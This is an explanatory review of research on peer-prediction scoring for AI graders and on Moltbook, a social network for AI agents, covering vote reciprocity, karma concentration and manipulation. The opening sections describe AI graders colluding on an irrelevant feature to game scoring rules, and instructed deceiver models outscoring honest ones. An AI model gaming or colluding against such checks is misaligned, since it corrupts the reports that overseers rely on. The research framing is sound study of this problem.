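If payments subtract the agreement expected by chance, graders earn nothing by approving everything, but two graders can still earn more than they would by reporting honestly if both base their grades on an irrelevant feature, such as the first letter of an essay. They would probably need to agree on that feature first, whereas each could start approving everything without the other. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that, in a simple setting with two possible impressions of each item, a designer can adjust the payments so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium. That result doesn't cover graders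 who also have extra information, such as that first letter.

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply peer prediction to language models. They score an answer by how much it helps a separate "expert" model predict another model's answer. Under their assumptions, honest answers form an equilibrium that gives every agent at least as high a score as any other equilibrium. But the proof only covers one agent changing its behaviour at a time, and they acknowledge that it doesn't extend to collusion.

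They also tested groups of four copies of a Llama model, with some instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the score penalised a single deceiver but favoured deceivers once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, the score still penalised deceivers when they were half the group, but results were mixed when they were three of the four. The deceivers had not coordinated their answers, so a group that planned its lies together might do better.

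Robertson proposes a scoring rule that needs no partner. The organiser asks the same model to grade the same work twice, in separate runs. If the two verdicts differ, the model loses 1 point. If they match, the organiser gives it other pieces of work until it repeats that verdict, then awards it points equal to the number of these extra pieces minus 1. A model that approves everything repeats its verdict on the first extra piece, so it earns nothing. The honest grader in the example would average about 0.45 points, but a grader that went by the first letter would average 1, because the rule rewards any consistent difference between pieces of work, even one unrelated to quality.

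## Moltbook, an agent network with votes but little reciprocity

Moltbook is a public social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. It has upvotes and reputation scores but does not pay agents. Agents choose what to respond to from a feed of posts by thousands of others, whereas in the mutual-checking game each agent met the same partner in every episode and earned points for its verdicts.

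### How an agent comes to vote

Moltbook works much like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities, comment on posts, and vote posts and comments up or down. Votes affect the author's reputation score, called *karma*. The homepage has a leaderboard based on karma, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that carries out tasks on its owner's computer. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) describe the agents' routine on Moltbook in *Form Without Function*. The owner installs a file called skill.md, which describes the site and gives general advice, such as upvoting helpful posts. It also tells the agent to download a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server at regular intervals and follow it step by step. The interval was initially a few hours, then 30 minutes from 5 February. A third file,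 rules.md, sets limits on what agents may do.

Moltbook can therefore edit one file, the checklist, and change the routine of every agent that downloads it. If thousands of agents start upvoting one another on the same day, a new instruction is a more likely cause than an agreement among the agents.

### Four million upvotes from unknown voters

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 40 days of activity, from 27 January to 9 March 2026.

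| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number collected | 1.3 million | 6.7 million |
| Upvotes | 3,156,630 | 851,483 |
| Share with no upvotes | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Downvotes | 19,340 | 1,084 |

Karma was highly concentrated. The median agent had 1 point, while the mean was 29. The paper reports a Gini coefficient of 0.935 in some places and 0.966 in another (0 means all agents have the same amount and 1 means one agent has everything). Karma had almost no correlation with how active an agent was (0.05).

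The researchers measured reciprocity by drawing an arrow from each agent to every agent it had interacted with. Of the 1,151,825 arrows, 3.3% had a matching arrow in the other direction. They compare this with 22% on Twitter and 30–60% in other human communities. But the Twitter figure counts users who follow each other, and a follow lasts until someone cancels it, whereas a comment has to be written each time.

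The 3.3% of links that were returned is also well above chance. If the 120,852 agents in the data had formed the same number of links at random, about 0.008% would have been returned. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely active agents, which are more likely than others to have links in both directions.

The 3.3% figure is based on responses to other agents' content, not votes. Two agents could exchange upvotes without commenting on each other's posts, or the reverse. Moltbook's agents cast about four million upvotes in those 40 days, but outsiders cannot tell how many were reciprocal because the public data give only the number of votes on each post, not who cast them.

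### What the other studies add

Reciprocity was higher at the start. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that agents had returned 19.7% of reply links in the first three and a half days. His totals imply 6,899 mutual pairs among 70,145 links, so he counted each pair as two returned links, as Zerhoudi and colleagues did. The fall to 3.3% therefore isn't explained by a difference in formula.

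Turnover may explain some of the low reciprocity, because agents that have left cannot reply to others. Among agents with at least five actions, 92.7% had gone silent by the last two days of the 40-day study. Missing data may also have lowered the later figure, because the researchers' software missed some replies deep inside discussions.

Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, counted 183,565 agents that had posted or commented on Moltbook by the end of July, of which only 45,507 had written a comment. The other 75% could receive comments but never returned one. The study also compared how comments link groups of three users on Moltbook and on Reddit, using six months of Reddit data from 2008, when the site had just begun letting users create communities. One user commenting on two others who never respond was more common on Moltbook, while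 two-way exchanges were more common on Reddit. This comparison is fairer than the one with Twitter because it applies the same measure to both sites.

A small number of agents also account for much of the commenting. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) maps the network and finds that 0.9% of agents formed a core with a large share of the connections. One agent had written 120,969 comments, almost 8% of the total, while the median agent had written one.

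De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that upvotes on Moltbook grow more slowly than comments, roughly as the number of comments to the power of 0.79. A post with ten times as many comments gets about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times on Reddit. The gap remained when they accounted for downvotes, the post's age and its author's standing.

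The studies disagree about whether agents with more karma have more followers. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.001, while *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.43. The samples probably explain much of the difference. Ting and colleagues started from 3,050 posts, so their sample included only agents that post. Zerhoudi and colleagues had 108,490 profiles, including some with very high karma and hardly any posts, and a few such outliers can bring a correlation close to zero.

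Ting and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that agents trust peers with a good record. A routine reproduced in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) suggests a simpler explanation. It instructs an agent to upvote everything it finds interesting, then follow any agent it has upvoted several times. The same votes would produce both karma and followers, so the two would rise together even if agents made no judgement about trust.

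| Study | Period covered in 2026 | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 13,875 | 115,031 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January – 9 March | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million |
| Sodano and colleagues | Not stated | 235,572 | 1,540,238 |
| Ting and colleagues | Not stated | 3,050 | 5,839 |
| Di Ciocco and colleagues | 28 January – 31 July | 3,251,763 | 17.7 million |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 27 January – 6 October | 4,189,979 | 19.6 million |

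### Why agents might not return favours

Zerhoudi and colleagues write that Moltbook agents keep no memory between sessions. An agent that forgets who helped it cannot return the favour, and mutual approval in the checking game stopped when both agents lost their memories. But Li, Han and Zhang (2026) explain in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* that owners can give OpenClaw agents memory files. These files rarely hold everything an agent has read, but a list of five favourite partners would take little space.

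Memory alone may not be enough for agents to reciprocate votes. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) say Moltbook's agents have memory, but found that what agents wrote barely changed in response to community feedback or to the agents they had dealt with. An agent would also need to know who had voted for it. If agents see only vote totals, as outsiders do, the voting is effectively a secret ballot.

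Karma cannot be exchanged for money, and Zerhoudi and colleagues see no practical reason for agents to take part. An agent also loses nothing by upvoting, so in the donation game both c (the giver's loss) and b (the recipient's gain) are close to zero. Agents therefore have little to gain or lose by trading votes.

The agents' owners may have more at stake. Posts by agents with more than 1,000 karma received at least one comment 95.8% of the time, compared with 40.4% for posts across the whole site. Popular authors collect karma, so this doesn't prove that karma brings attention. But the feed ranks posts by score, so anyone promoting a cryptocurrency token has a reason to want votes.

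Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that agents ignored the advice to upvote until it became a step in their checklist. Using archived copies of the three instruction files, they compared activity before and after six changes. One change, around 1 March, redesigned the checklist. It added a step to "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy" and made replying to activity on the agents' own posts the top priority.

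| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Comments with an upvote | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Posts with an upvote | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| Discussions in which the post's author took part | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

Only one of the first three rows rose, by 0.4 percentage points, whereas all three should have risen sharply if agents reliably did whatever was on the checklist. But agents had not simply ignored the earlier advice, since 62.5% of posts already had an upvote.

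The test was weak, however, because it covered only four days after the change. It also split the data at 5 March, the date of the first archived copy, so some agents in the "before" group may already have had the new checklist. The same redesign added an instruction not to post merely because time had passed, which probably explains much of the fall in posts and could also have affected voting.

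Evidence from the other changes is mixed. After Moltbook limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. But they averaged 3.57 posts, which is above the limit.

After the largest community banned cryptocurrency promotion, the number of such posts there fell by 83%. But their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that all other posts fell by about 79%. Most of the drop therefore had a cause other than the ban.

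### Who manipulated the votes?

The clearest signs of manipulation involve accounts that appear to belong to one person. A pseudonymous blog post, *21 Accounts Own 71% of All Reputation* (2026), examined karma totals on 3 April. Seventeen accounts with names such as agent_smith and agent_smith_21 held 304,503 points, about 35% of the total it found. Four of them were created within 76 minutes. Together with four other accounts, the seventeen held 71% of the total.

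Those percentages may be too high. The blog's total is about 8.5 points per agent, but Zerhoudi and colleagues report an average of 29. If their average is right, the 21 accounts held about 20% of all karma.

Ordinary voting is also unlikely to explain the largest score. The top account had about 235,000 points and, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues, only four posts. No post in their data had more than 7,858 upvotes, so if each upvote is worth one point, four posts could have earned at most about 31,000. The rest must have come from comments, deleted posts or something other than normal votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues call the karma of such accounts "externally allocated" but do not show who allocated it.

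Zerhoudi and colleagues list the ten authors who produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content. For five of them, such content made up 64–65% of their output, and each received between 11,210 and 13,350 upvotes. One owner running several copies of an agent could produce that similarity, and the copies could have voted for one another, but only Moltbook's private voting records could confirm this.

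A software fault gave people another way to interfere. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes a database that gave anyone "full read and write access to all platform data", including the access keys of 1.5 million agents. An intruder could have changed scores directly or used the keys to vote as other people's agents, though the fault itself isn't evidence that anyone did. Moltbook fixed it within hours of Wiz's warning.

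Gizmodo's *It Turns Out Social Media for AI Agents Is a Security Nightmare* describes a tool that let people post on Moltbook directly, without an AI model. De Marzo and colleagues cite Wiz's finding that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude the opposite, that Moltbook has "no bot farms", because almost every linked account on the social network X controlled only one agent. However, one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no biography, as accounts opened only for registration would. Their method also misses agents with no linked owner.

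None of these cases shows agents deciding for themselves to trade votes. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that public records rarely reveal whether an agent acted on its own judgement or on its owner's instructions. To find out, researchers would need the owners' prompts as well as the votes.

### Changes since March 2026

Meta bought Moltbook in March and planned to bring its team into the company's work on superintelligence, according to Exame's *A Meta comprou a rede social para bots de IA* (2026). The site has since become much quieter. De Marzo and colleagues found that weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 soon after launch, then fell by more than 90%. By early October, only a few tens of new agents became active each day.

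The remaining activity is more concentrated. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) examined 24,538 posts and found that ten accounts wrote 52% of those from June to September, compared with 6% for the top ten during the early rush. One account averaged 410 posts a day, although the public limit of one every 30 minutes allows only 48 a day. Exame could not tell whether such accounts had special permission. The sharpest changes began in June, so the sale may not have caused them.

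By October the site listed 2.92 million registered agents, but only 214,000 had a verified link to a human owner. Its instructions still told agents to return every 30 minutes, and voting was part of the recommended routine. Seven months of data should now allow a much better test of the checklist theory than the original four days.

A smaller site could also make favours easier to exchange. An agent that reads the feed today is likely to meet the same few authors repeatedly, which raises the chance that its favours will be repaid. Di Ciocco and colleagues still found mostly one-way commenting up to the end of July, but they combined all six months of data, so the much busier early weeks could hide a recent increase in reciprocity.
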